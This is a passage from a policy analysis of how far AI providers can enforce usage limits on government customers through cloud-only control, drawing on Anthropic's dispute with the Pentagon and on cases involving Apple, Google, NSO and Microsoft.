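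Mythos shows that a good enough model can soften retaliation. Agencies that want the next version have a reason to argue against punishing its maker, so a provider that stays ahead can hope for allies inside the government. However, the agencies could use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity without conceding anything on Anthropic's two red lines, surveillance and autonomous weapons, so their interest isn't evidence that those limits had become acceptable.

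Neither episode directly tests cloud-only control, and nothing in the litigation does either. Anthropic did not run Claude Gov, and it never accused the Pentagon of breaking a restriction. They disagreed over whether future terms would include the restrictions. In a direct test, a provider that controls the running model would block a use the Pentagon considers lawful, then refuse to remove the block when asked. If that has happened, neither side has made it public.

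The dispute tests the provider's resolve, which cloud-only control also requires. Holding the weights would not have protected Anthropic from the President's order or the ban on contractors. It might have made those measures more likely, because the claim about a kill switch would then have been true.

### When the customer is a foreign state

A foreign ministry has fewer ways than the US government to punish an American provider. It can cancel contracts, fine the company's local subsidiary or close its market, but it can't invoke the Defense Production Act or have the Pentagon blacklist the company. If the model runs only in American data centres, the ministry also can't order a local host to hand over the weights. The provider loses that protection if the model is installed in the ministry's own sovereign cloud.

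Having local staff makes a provider easier to compel. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a voting app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian stores, after the authorities threatened to prosecute individual employees. Both companies had complete control of their stores, but their ability to refuse depended on people in Moscow who could be arrested.

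Support from its own government can greatly help a provider resist a foreign government's demands. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into encrypted backups, including those of users abroad, according to The Washington Post. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than build the access. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand that would have reached Americans' data. The Financial Times later reported a new order limited to British users. US support thus seems to have protected Americans but not Apple's customers in Britain.

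If Washington wants the foreign customer served, the provider is in the same position as Anthropic was. The Defense Production Act defines national defence to include military assistance to foreign nations. A president could therefore argue that an AI company must keep supplying an ally even if the company accuses that ally of breaking a surveillance limit. The argument would face the same objections as an order on the Pentagon's behalf, and nobody has tested it for AI. The White House could also press the company informally, since a company that wants federal contracts and export licences has reason to comply. NSO's reported return to Saudi Arabia suggests that such pressure might lead a provider to resume service.

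If the US government wants a foreign customer cut off, the provider faces little risk at home in doing so, but it may have no choice about when or why. The export controls that made Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June did not depend on any customer breaking Anthropic's policy. A foreign ministry that saw this would conclude that obeying the provider's rules does not secure its access, so it would have less reason to obey them.

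A provider is probably in the strongest position when its own government agrees with the restriction or doesn't care, the customer is abroad, and the customer can reach few of the provider's staff or servers. Microsoft was in roughly this position when it cut off Unit 8200, except that it had employees in Israel.
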